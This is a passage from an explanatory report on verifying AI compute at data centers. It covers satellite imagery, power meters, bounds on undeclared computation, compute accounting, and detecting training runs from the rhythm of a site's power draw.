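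Even a correct power estimate doesn't establish which chips a site uses, so its computing capacity remains uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the whole site's computing hardware at 237 MW, with the speed of 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds while computing capacity more than quadrupled, because Google would be installing newer TPUs. Epoch AI infers which TPUs are there from estimates of what Google owned at the time, whereas a verifier with access to the site could inspect them directly.

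Some rules don't need that much precision. Epoch AI counts an H100 as about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so its estimate for Omaha is about 3.9 × 10^20. The revoked American rule on clusters had a threshold of 10^20. Omaha would exceed it even if the true figure were only half the estimate, provided that fast enough networking connected the machines, which satellite images can't show. A 100 MW site full of H100s would be much closer to the threshold. Its 60,600 chips could together perform at most 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, but only half that in 16-bit. An error of a factor of 1.4 could put the site on either side of the threshold, and so could the choice of number format.

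Images are also independent of the operator's announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The Federation considers imagery better suited to following construction than to monitoring a finished site, where little changes on the outside.

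### Power and sites that the meters miss

A meter at the edge of the property measures only what the utility delivers. Many large data centers now generate some of their own electricity, usually with natural gas turbines, and a verifier who relied on the utility's figures would miss that electricity.

The Federation of American Scientists describes such a case at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. The company had clearance for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from an airplane showed 35 by April 2025. The following month, the local utility said it was supplying 150 MW, which doesn't include the turbines' output. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

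Turbines are hard to conceal because they need exhaust stacks, fuel and usually an air-quality permit. A verifier can look for all three and can also meter the cables between the generators and the computers. The same goes for diesel backup generators, which could power a site for longer than an emergency requires.

Finding an undeclared site is harder. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It finds most sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases, but it has found some by accident, as when its analysts noticed Amazon and Microsoft buildings while looking for a Meta site in Ohio. The Federation of American Scientists doesn't think ordinary satellite images are a good way to find data centers from scratch.

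Investigators are more likely to find a hidden data center if they combine several kinds of evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a data center disguised as an ordinary building may still have an unusual electricity bill, and that one with an ordinary bill may look suspicious from the air. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply data centers, since a large site needs many specialized parts besides chips. They also mention infrared images, news reports and social media posts about construction. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites.

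The operator could try to avoid aerial surveillance by building underground, but it would still have to run compressors and fans, whose vibrations sensitive instruments might detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed, where a verifier might search for heat, sound or visible structures. It starts from the premise that nobody knows whether underwater sites could be large enough to train the most advanced models.

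Undeclared hardware could also be in a declared building. Baker and colleagues propose borrowing another IAEA practice, design information verification, in which inspectors check that a facility matches its plans. The IAEA does this partly with a laser scanner that can detect structural changes of a few millimeters. Such a scanner should easily find a hidden server room, as long as inspectors may scan the whole building.

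Small sites are the hardest to cover. If a rule required meters only at sites above 10 MW, a site drawing 9.9 MW would not need one, yet it could run 6,000 chips on the assumptions above. Ten such sites would have almost the capacity of the 100 MW example, and the operator might be able to train a single model across all ten if the network connections were good enough.

Lowering the threshold would bring in many more buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At the low end of this power range, electricity use alone doesn't distinguish a data center from a hospital, a large hotel or a refrigerated warehouse. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. If efficiency kept improving by a factor of 1.6 per year, the same computing capacity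 would need less than 0.6 MW after five years. A fixed threshold in megawatts would therefore miss more computing capacity every year.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for the buildings. Fewer than twenty factories can make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check where it went. Google's manufacturers could supply a list of its TPUs. If a fifth of the chips on the list were missing, satellite estimates would be too imprecise to reveal it, but inspectors could find the gap by counting the chips in the racks, without any on-chip feature. A feature that regularly reported each chip's location would make the count faster, though the verifier would still need the factory's list to know which chips had failed to report.

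## Quantity: how much computation the energy allows

A verifier who has counted the chips in the racks knows the most computation they could perform, but not how much they did. Every operation uses energy, so the verifier could use an electricity meter to estimate the amount. The operator would declare its work, and the verifier would calculate how much energy that work should have taken and ask about any excess. The accuracy of this check is limited by the conversion from energy to operations, which is imprecise.

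### Why one energy total fits many amounts of work

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a tiny electrical capacitance, and the energy this takes rises with the square of the supply voltage. Energy per operation is therefore roughly

share of the circuitry that switches × capacitance per operation × voltage².

Clock speed doesn't appear in the formula because a chip that runs twice as fast at the same voltage draws twice the switching power but also does twice as many operations. The overhead is the power that the chip and its surroundings draw whether or not the chip is computing.

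The operator controls every term in the formula, and a meter outside the chip can't measure any of them separately. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much these terms matter by multiplying matrices on an Nvidia A100, an older GPU than the H100, in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule, or pJ) to 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much.

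Most of that range came from the number format. With everything else fixed, an operation in 32-bit floating point, the most energy-intensive format, took about 13.5 times as much energy as one on 8-bit whole numbers. The format of the matrices doesn't always show which arithmetic the chip used, because a chip can imitate one format with another. On Nvidia's GB200, multiplying 32-bit matrices using 16-bit arithmetic gave about 40% more work per watt than native 32-bit arithmetic, according to *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026).

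The data values changed the energy by a factor of 1.88. A circuit uses energy when a bit flips between 0 and 1. In the simulations in *Improving Efficiency in Neural Network Accelerator Using Operands Hamming Distance optimization* (2020), energy rose linearly with the number of flips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an earlier test in which an A100 multiplied two large matrices, once with fixed values and once with random ones. The random version drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower, so the same number of operations took roughly 1.7 times the energy. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that bit flips explain such differences.

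Memory use made a difference of only 4% in the A100 measurements, because matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches. The effect should be larger for workloads that fetch more data per operation. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) attributed 17.9% of the energy of a large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200 to moving data. They cut this to 12.6% by rewriting the program without changing the multiplication.

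Kimpson, Baker and Graham couldn't test the effect of voltage because the cluster they used did not let them set the clock speed. They assumed that voltage can vary by about 10% in either direction, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

Software maturity can affect efficiency even more than voltage does. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) ran the same image-recognition model on the B200 and its successor, the B300. The B200 processed 8.8 images per joule and the B300 only 2.9. They suspect the cause was either slow launching of many small programs or Nvidia software not yet well tuned for the B300. A verifier who assumed that the newer chip was at least as efficient as the older one would have overestimated the B300's work about threefold.

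These differences are too large for a simple energy threshold to work. The revoked American reporting rule counted integer and floating-point operations alike. 10^26 operations take about 22 gigawatt-hours at 0.786 pJ each and about 540 gigawatt-hours at 19.5 pJ each. Wasil and colleagues' suggestion that energy should give a reasonable estimate of FLOP holds only if the verifier already knows a lot about the work.

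A better model of the chip can make the conversion much more accurate. Liu and colleagues predicted the energy use of various programs on a B200. With a fixed energy per FLOP, their predictions were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at worst. Counting operations and data transfers separately cut the average error to 0.69%. But they took these counts from the chip's own performance counters, which in a self-operated fleet are only the operator's records.

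### A bound on undeclared computation

Kimpson, Baker and Graham express the remaining uncertainty as a number, β (beta). It is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of everything the machine could have done in the declared number format. If β is 0.2, the machine may have done undeclared work equal to up to a fifth of its capacity over the period.

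As before, C is the machine's peak rate, here in the declared format, and T is the length of the period, so C × T is its capacity over the period. The other symbols are:

- h, the utilization, which is the number of declared operations divided by C × T
- r₁ and r₂, the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation
- r₀, the lowest possible energy per undeclared operation
- ΔE, the gap between the lowest and highest plausible overhead energy
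- b = ΔE / (r₀ × C × T), the overhead slack, which is that gap converted into operations and divided by capacity
- γ (gamma), the peak speed in the format of the undeclared work divided by the peak speed in the declared format

Undeclared work has to fit within two limits:

energy limit = h × (r₂ − r₁) / r₀ + b

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

β is the smaller of the two. The energy limit exists because the verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, including work at the highest plausible cost, r₂. If the declared work really cost only r₁ per operation, the difference could have paid for something else. The capacity limit says that undeclared work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

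In an invented example, a machine can do 100 operations in the period and the operator declares 50 of them, so h is 0.5. Each declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and an undeclared one uses at least 0.5. The declared work could therefore have used anywhere from 40 to 60 units, and the 20-unit difference is enough for 40 undeclared operations. An overhead slack of 0.05 adds 5 more operations, so the energy limit is 45 operations, or 0.45. If both kinds of work use the same format, γ is 1 and the capacity limit is 0.5, so β is the smaller limit, 0.45.

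For the same machine at other levels of utilization, the limits are:

| Utilization h | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A machine with little declared work has plenty of free time, but unexplained energy use would stand out. When a machine is nearly full, its energy use is large and uncertain, but it has hardly any free time. Since the operator chooses how much work to declare, a verifier can promise in advance only the worst case over all levels of utilization, which is about 0.47 here.

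The bound assumes that the operator can't forge the meter's readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham also treat the meter as perfect, because random errors in the readings average out over a long period. A more precise meter would not reduce β, since the uncertainty is about what each joule was used for.

The other assumption is that the declared work ran. A meter can't confirm this, so the verifier needs another check, such as re-execution. If none of the 50 declared operations in the example had run, the energy that honest work might have used would be enough for 125 undeclared ones, which is more than the machine can do, so energy would place no limit on undeclared work. This assumption is harder to accept than the first when the firm writes its own usage records.

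### What the A100 measurements show

For their main result, Kimpson, Baker and Graham supposed that the operator declared 16-bit work and that the verifier had confirmed the format. The cost of a declared operation then lay between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. The cheapest undeclared operation, in 8-bit arithmetic, added 0.51 pJ. (This is less than the 0.786 pJ above because it leaves out power that the chip would have drawn anyway.) The plausible overhead varied by 41.2 watts, and the A100's published peak is 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. The overhead slack comes to

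b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 10^-12 × 3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 0.26.

The worst case is a utilization of 0.42, where the two limits meet:

energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

capacity limit = (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

So the meter readings can't rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of what the machine could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as arithmetic in the declared format.

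This result may be too pessimistic. It assumes the least favorable values for the energy use of declared work, the energy use of undeclared work and the overhead all at once, and perhaps no real workload can combine them. The undeclared operations that used the least energy also multiplied zeros, which does no useful work. Using the speeds the chip reached in the tests instead of Nvidia's published peaks lowers the worst case to 0.91.

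Kimpson, Baker and Graham used another A100 to test how much undeclared work could escape notice in practice. A run with undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity passed the energy test. The formula allows 0.72 at the same utilization. The true worst case for this chip and this kind of check therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower figure is the stronger evidence against relying on energy alone, because it doesn't depend on an unlikely combination of extremes.

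A fleet of 100,000 A100s has a 16-bit capacity of about 8.1 × 10^25 operations over a 720-hour month. If the same fractions applied to that fleet, a β of 0.41 would leave room for 3.3 × 10^25 undeclared operations, three times the European Union's threshold for a training run, and a β of 1.16 for 9.4 × 10^25. The paper doesn't claim that its results carry over to a fleet. In a real data center, the operator also decides how to spread declared work across machines, and nobody has worked out how that affects the bound.

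Several features of the tests could make β too low. Kimpson, Baker and Graham used one GPU model with one driver on one cluster. The clock speed barely changed during the measurements, so an operator that controls the clock has more freedom than they measured. They also read the energy from a counter on the chip, which was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating. A verifier's meter would sit further from the chip and would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which makes the overhead less certain.

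Newer chips may also allow more computation. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 4-bit arithmetic on the B200 at about four times the speed of 16-bit. If γ rose from 2 to 4 and the other A100 figures stayed the same, the worst case would rise from 1.16 to about 1.56.

This matters less if the verifier is worried only about hidden training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham doubt that anyone could train a frontier model with 8-bit whole numbers. If the undeclared work must use 16-bit arithmetic, their worst case falls to 0.66. But the B200 also has an 8-bit floating-point format that runs at twice the 16-bit speed, and the 0.66 figure doesn't apply if developers can train well in that format.

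### What else the verifier would have to know

The paper arranges the ways to reduce β in a "capability ladder". Each row below keeps everything in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β | Where it would come from |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | Re-execution or a cryptographic proof |
| The chip's clock speed and memory use | Not estimated | Signed readings from the chip, a fixed clock speed, or a sensor near the rack |
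| The energy cost of the declared work | 0.34 | Re-execution on the verifier's own hardware |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much as the AI workloads tested | 0.071 | An assumption about what the operator would hide |
| The overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 | An assumption about the state of the chip |

A facility meter provides the energy total but none of these. Even the 1.16 in the top row depends on a separate check of the format.

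Clock speed is the most awkward missing measurement. A verifier who knew it could look up the voltage, but no suitable method of measuring clock speed is ready for use. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio emissions. A signed reading from the chip would also give the speed, but it would be an on-chip feature, which outside monitoring is supposed to replace. Without the clock speed, re-execution hardly helps and β stays at about 1, because the operator may have run the work at a different voltage from the verifier.

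Even with the clock speed, the β of 0.34 depends on how closely the verifier's hardware matches the operator's. Kimpson, Baker and Graham assumed a gap of 0.05 pJ per operation. When they repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results differed by 2–3%, which would give a β of about 0.3. Other chips may be less uniform. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports notable differences between individual H100 and H200 GPUs under different power limits. For hardware from another vendor, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried a gap of 0.2 pJ, which raises β to about 0.54.

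A verifier of Google's fleet would have to either rerun the work on Nvidia GPUs and face the larger gap, or use TPUs and depend on chips designed by the firm it was checking. Baker and colleagues warn that hidden functions in such chips could compromise the comparison, and suggest that the verifier also run a converted version of the code on hardware it trusts. The verifier could in principle emulate the operator's chips in software, but one expert they interviewed put the overhead at around 10,000 times, which rules out all but very small tests.

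The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that undeclared work uses more energy per operation, not from better monitoring. Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran part of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, on ordinary text in two configurations. The more efficient one used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times the earlier figure of 0.51 pJ. If all undeclared work uses at least that much, the same unexplained energy allows about a fifth as many operations. They don't claim that every useful computation uses this much energy, and an operator with a more efficient workload could exceed the bound.

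The final step, which brings β to 0.059, assumes that the chip was busy throughout and that its overhead could not have been as low as that of a cold, unused chip. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of what remains. A trustworthy direct reading of the overhead would halve β to 0.030, but that would need another source of data inside the site.

Even 0.059 is a lot of computation in a large fleet. For the 100,000 A100s, again assuming that the single-chip figure carries over, it would allow 4.8 × 10^24 undeclared operations a month. At that rate, the total would pass the European threshold in a little over two months and 10^26 in 21 months. Even if every restriction is granted, energy measurements could rule out a large hidden run completed quickly, but not one spread over a year or two.

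### Accounting for the declared work

The RAND working paper starts from the declared work instead, using a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Unlike a power meter alone, this method always includes a check on what the operator says it ran, usually through re-execution. The verifier then estimates how much computing those workloads should have needed and compares the estimate with the sensor readings. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing, the operator could have run little else.

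The simplest version counts chip-hours. A meter on the power supply to each server can show when its chips were active, which is far easier than working out how many operations they did. The verifier then calculates

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilization).

Chips can't reach 100% utilization because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. According to Baker and colleagues, training runs commonly reach about 50%.

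Suppose 10,000 chips run for 720 hours, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The operator declares 1.04 × 10^25 operations, which is 40% of the cluster's peak capacity. If the verifier thinks 50% was achievable, the declared work accounts for about 5.8 million chip-hours and leaves 1.4 million unexplained. At 50% utilization, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^24 undeclared operations in those hours, or 10% of peak capacity. The capacity limit in the β formula would allow undeclared work of up to 60% of peak capacity, even with γ at 1, because it is calculated as if the declared work could have run at full peak speed and left the chips free for the rest of the month.

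The method can therefore give a much tighter bound than an energy reading, but it depends heavily on the estimate of achievable utilization. If the verifier had assumed 40%, the declared work would have accounted for every chip-hour, and an operator able to reach 50% would have had 1.4 million chip-hours to spare without the verifier noticing. If the verifier insisted on 50% and the operator could honestly reach only 40%, the same 1.4 million hours would raise a false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the operator run its work more efficiently, perhaps for a fee, since the operator would save money.

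For TPUs, Google is the main source for both unknowns in the formula, the peak speed and the achievable utilization. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip vendor might collude with the operator by understating a chip's performance, and here Google is both vendor and operator. They propose comparing the chips with known reference chips, or taking samples apart layer by layer and scanning the circuits, which would check the peak speed. To learn the achievable utilization, the verifier would have to run its own large workloads on TPUs, or rely on theoretical models and any results other TPU users were willing to share.

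Another version of compute accounting converts power into operations. The verifier multiplies the power at each moment by the operations the chip should perform per joule, adds up the results over time, and compares the total with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think the error could be small for any given workload. The A100 results are consistent with that, but only when the verifier can rerun the workload and knows the clock speed. For 16-bit work with unknown data, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two.

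A count derived from power includes every operation the hardware executed, while declarations normally count each distinct operation once. Training programs often recalculate intermediate results because that is quicker than fetching them from memory. If a run with 10^25 distinct operations repeats 30% of them, the hardware executes 1.3 × 10^25. A verifier who allowed for no repetition would wrongly conclude that an honest run included 3 × 10^24 undeclared operations. If the verifier allowed for 30% repetition, a run that repeated nothing could hide that many undeclared operations. The problem is smaller for inference, where programs normally don't repeat operations this way.

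A verifier could also check whether the pattern of each chip's power draw or data traffic matches the declared workload, and count only the chip-hours that match. Baker and colleagues suggest using this check alongside the chip-hour calculation, since a new technique that raised utilization above the verifier's estimate might also change the pattern.

They expect all these off-chip methods to remain imprecise and consider them best suited to rules that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing. They also expect that tolerance to become riskier over time, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of AI capability, while the total supply keeps growing. If a fleet's capacity doubles and β stays the same, the amount of computation that could go undeclared also doubles.

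## Kind of work: detecting training at a site's power meter

Second-by-second changes in a site's power draw might show whether it is using its electricity for training or inference, which a monthly energy total can't. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. If the operator has declared only inference, a verifier with a fast enough meter could look for this pattern.

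### Why training has a rhythm

Training a large model means repeating one cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In each iteration, every accelerator runs the model on its own share of the training data and calculates how the parameters should change. The accelerators then exchange these results so they all apply the same update, and none can start the next iteration until the exchange ends.

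*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes readings from a real training job. It reports that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while it computes and can drop close to its idle power while it communicates. The chips all pause at once, so the drops add up. A job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026).

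The rate at which a run repeats this cycle, called its iteration cadence, is often about once a second, or 1 hertz (Hz). Power grid engineers already worry about the resulting power swings. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites a white paper in which NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, calls these swings "periodic, repetitive, and sustained".

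Inference usually has no such beat. Requests arrive at irregular times, and some answers take much longer than others. The servers keep adding new requests and dropping finished ones, so the chips don't all pause at once. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes GPU power readings that drop repeatedly during training and show irregular bursts during inference.

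### Why a billing meter misses it

Utilities usually compare a large customer's planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. Each interval contains hundreds of training iterations, so its average does not show individual ones.

Suppose the 50,000-GPU job repeats its cycle once a second, drawing 35 MW for 70% of each cycle and 7 MW for the other 30%. Its average power is 26.6 MW, and a 15-minute average would differ from that by less than 10 kW, depending on where in the cycle the interval ends. A steady inference load of 26.6 MW would therefore give practically the same reading. Google's five-minute samples of its machines' power are no better for distinguishing the two, because each sample falls at an arbitrary point in the cycle.

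Interval readings do show slower patterns. Power use for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines, whereas a training run can stay near full power for months. But this difference fades when both kinds of work share the same machines. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) models such a site from records of 98,000 batch jobs and 44 million inference requests. In the model, queued batch jobs filled the capacity that inference left idle, so total power often varied less than it would have with either kind of work alone.

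### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for a meter that takes several readings a second. The verifier owns the meter and protects it against tampering, while the operator controls everything behind it.

The main difficulty is that the cadence drifts. Every iteration has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency will lose the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where the signal can also change frequency over time. It has four steps:

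1. The detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. For each frame it calculates a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It looks only at frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, divided into 23 narrow bins.
2. It divides the strength of each bin by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A typical bin scores about 0, and a bin ten times as strong as the median scores 2.3. This keeps a change in the site's overall power from looking like a rhythm.
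3. It searches for the best path through the frames, choosing one bin in each. The path gains the score of every bin it passes through and loses one point for each bin it moves up or down between frames.
4. It compares the path's average score per frame with a threshold.

The average score is

V = (sum of bin scores along the path − number of bins moved) / number of frames.

If training makes one bin ten times as strong as the median in every frame, and the position of that peak shifts by one bin on ten occasions, then V = (36 × 2.3 − 10) / 36 ≈ 2.0. Random noise also has a best path, but its peaks move erratically between bins, and following them lowers the score. In one simulated inference trace, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

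### Results in simulation

Kimpson and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that its false-alarm rate (the share of compliant activity it wrongly flags) was 1% on traces in which the operator ran the inference it had declared. They then simulated 200 traces of 300 seconds in which a large training run dominated the site and 200 in which inference took its place. Both sets also contained four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (further training of an existing model, usually on less data), which together had a tenth of the peak power.

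The detector caught every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% when it drifted by 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% with no drift but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

The meter doesn't have to be very fast, but there is a sharp limit to how slow it can be:

| Readings per second | Averaging time of each reading | Training runs detected |
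|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

A meter that averages over a full second covers one whole cycle of a 1 Hz run. Wherever the second starts, it contains the same mixture of high and low power, so the reading barely changes. Sampling too slowly causes a different problem. A meter can directly measure frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so a meter that takes 2 readings a second can directly measure only up to 1 Hz. Faster cadences appear in the readings as slower ones, and the detector still finds them. But many meters filter out these signals, and a verifier using such a meter would need at least 3.4 readings a second to keep the whole search band.

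No one has yet tested the detector on a real facility with many accelerators. All the detection and false-alarm rates above come from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100 and found that its power draw of about 370 watts changed by only a few watts with each iteration. A single card has no other cards to wait for, so this measurement is weak evidence of how a cluster's power would vary.

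The training half of the simulation comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They chose a cadence of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz and an average power drop of 30%, based on published reports, because measurements from the newest data centers weren't public. If the real drop is closer to the 80% that Jensen and colleagues describe, training should be easier to detect than in the simulations. The inference half has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how serving software works and haven't checked it against measured power. They deliberately made it noisy, but the false-alarm rate at a real site could still be quite different.

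Vercellino and colleagues have published some better data. They recorded the power of H100 servers every 0.1 seconds during training, fine-tuning and inference, using up to 16 servers with four GPUs each. The power was sampled often enough for the detector, but the recordings come from the machines' own sensors, and the study's whole-facility profiles come from a model.

### What it costs to hide

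A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an honest site would trigger about three false alarms every day. Kimpson and colleagues solve this by combining the windows into one running total. They rank each window's score against 5,000 simulated windows without the large training run and find p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. The window is then worth

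e = 1 / (2√p),

and the detector multiplies these values together as the day goes on. It raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window that outscores all 5,000 has a p of about 1/5,000 and is worth about 35, so two such windows are enough. An unremarkable window, with a p of 0.5, is worth 0.7 and pulls the product down.

In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, this test raised three false alarms. If a verifier restarted the test every morning, an honest site would have a false alarm about once every two years. False alarms may be more frequent at real sites, because the same background job could cause similar readings for weeks.

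An operator who knows how the detector works can try to avoid it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight strategies at 46 settings in total, and the detector caught at least 95% of training windows at 43 of them. They then tried a variant of the most successful strategy, and this variant escaped detection in 73% of windows. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87% of the runs that used it.

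More monitoring wouldn't catch most of the rest. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so this test would never flag them. A single site could therefore pass the test for a year while training the whole time.

The better argument for the meter is that hiding training from it takes much more computation. The variant made the model learn less from the same amount of computation, although it did not slow the machines down. In small tests on a model with 30 million parameters, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss, a measure of the model's error. Adjusting the training settings of both the honest and the hidden run reduced the extra computation only to 81%. A second form needed 267% more. It escaped in 55% of windows, but the daily test always caught it within six hours.

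If the 93% overhead held for a large model, a run that normally takes 60 days would take 116 days on the same chips. That delay would badly hurt a company short of computing capacity, but a government determined to get around a treaty might accept it. Nobody knows whether the figure holds at that size, and there may be strategies with less overhead that Kimpson and colleagues didn't try.

### Inference that looks like training

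The detector finds any regular cycle in a site's power, whether or not training causes it. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with inference whose load rose and fell at 0.9 Hz. Their three classifiers, which combined the detector's score or the shape of the power trace with other features, all flagged this load as training every time. The classifiers also flagged an ordinary program with a similar cycle and a simulated oscillation in a chip's power controls.

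Inference with a regular power cycle could easily occur at a compliant site. An operator running a model over millions of stored documents doesn't have to wait for users, so it can fill the machines with equal batches and process them one after another. Testing a model on a large set of questions works in much the same way. A separate pool of servers that only processes incoming prompts may also develop a regular cycle under heavy load.

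Power oscillations caused by the chips' own controls should matter less at a large site. Kimpson and colleagues measured one at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on an A100. The controllers on different cards run independently, so their swings partly cancel. With 10,000 cards, the combined swing would be about 100 times that of one card, whereas synchronized training would produce a swing 10,000 times that of one card.

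A verifier could keep a list of harmless rhythms in each site's power draw, though it would need access to the equipment to compile one. A better detector wouldn't solve the problem, because no detector that measures only power can distinguish two jobs with the same power trace. An alarm can justify asking the operator which job was running and then checking the answer in another way, but it would be poor grounds for a penalty.

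### Training that the rules allow

A rule with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP permits any number of smaller training runs. In the simulations, small runs and fine-tuning make up only a tenth of the peak power. If a site uses half its power for permitted runs, the detector will find their rhythms too, and the verifier will have to work out how large each run is.

The size of the swing gives only a rough answer. Suppose the meter shows a 10 MW swing at a steady cadence for 30 days. If power drops by 30% in each cycle, as in Ko and Zhu's model, the run draws 33 MW at its peak. If it drops by 80%, the run draws only 12.5 MW. At 1.5 kW per chip and 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, these correspond to

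- 22,200 chips and 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or
- 8,300 chips and 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The first run is more than twice the European Union's threshold, and the second is below it. The verifier could narrow the range by learning how far power normally drops on that hardware. The site's total energy helps little because it bounds the amount of computation only loosely.

### Slow cycles and loose synchronization

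The detector covers only part of the range of frequencies reported in the literature. Choukse and colleagues say that power can drop from about once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on job size. They found most of the variation in their own trace between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Jensen and colleagues based a test on the same trace and observed that its largest dips came about 22 seconds apart (0.045 Hz). Mughees and colleagues describe communication cycles as fast as 20 to 40 Hz.

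The power swings of Google's TPUs may also fall partly outside the detector's search band. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025), Google's own account of the problem, reports swings of tens of megawatts that repeat as often as every few seconds and continue for weeks or months. A three-second cycle (0.33 Hz) is just inside the band, but a five-second cycle (0.2 Hz) is outside it.

The verifier can extend the band to lower frequencies by watching for longer. A 16-second frame contains about five cycles at the slowest cadence the detector covers. Five 22-second cycles take 110 seconds, and 36 overlapping frames of that length take about 34 minutes instead of five minutes. The longer wait matters little when a run lasts weeks, but the cadence has more time to drift within each frame.

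Training that isn't tightly synchronized is harder to detect. In asynchronous training, the chips don't all wait for each other before continuing, so their pauses needn't coincide. Kimpson and colleagues leave out operators that abandon synchronization altogether, but they tested one loosely timed run. Their three classifiers detected it in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces.

Most developers have had good reason to keep training synchronized, because asynchronous methods can make a model less accurate or slower to learn. That may change for reasons unrelated to verification. Choukse and colleagues urge the designers of training software to explore less synchronous methods, which would put less strain on the grid. If the designers succeed, they will also weaken the signal that detection at the meter depends on.

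### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers to a set of problems, a grading system scores them, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers can take much of the computation. Although this step is part of training, the chips run the same process as when the model answers users.

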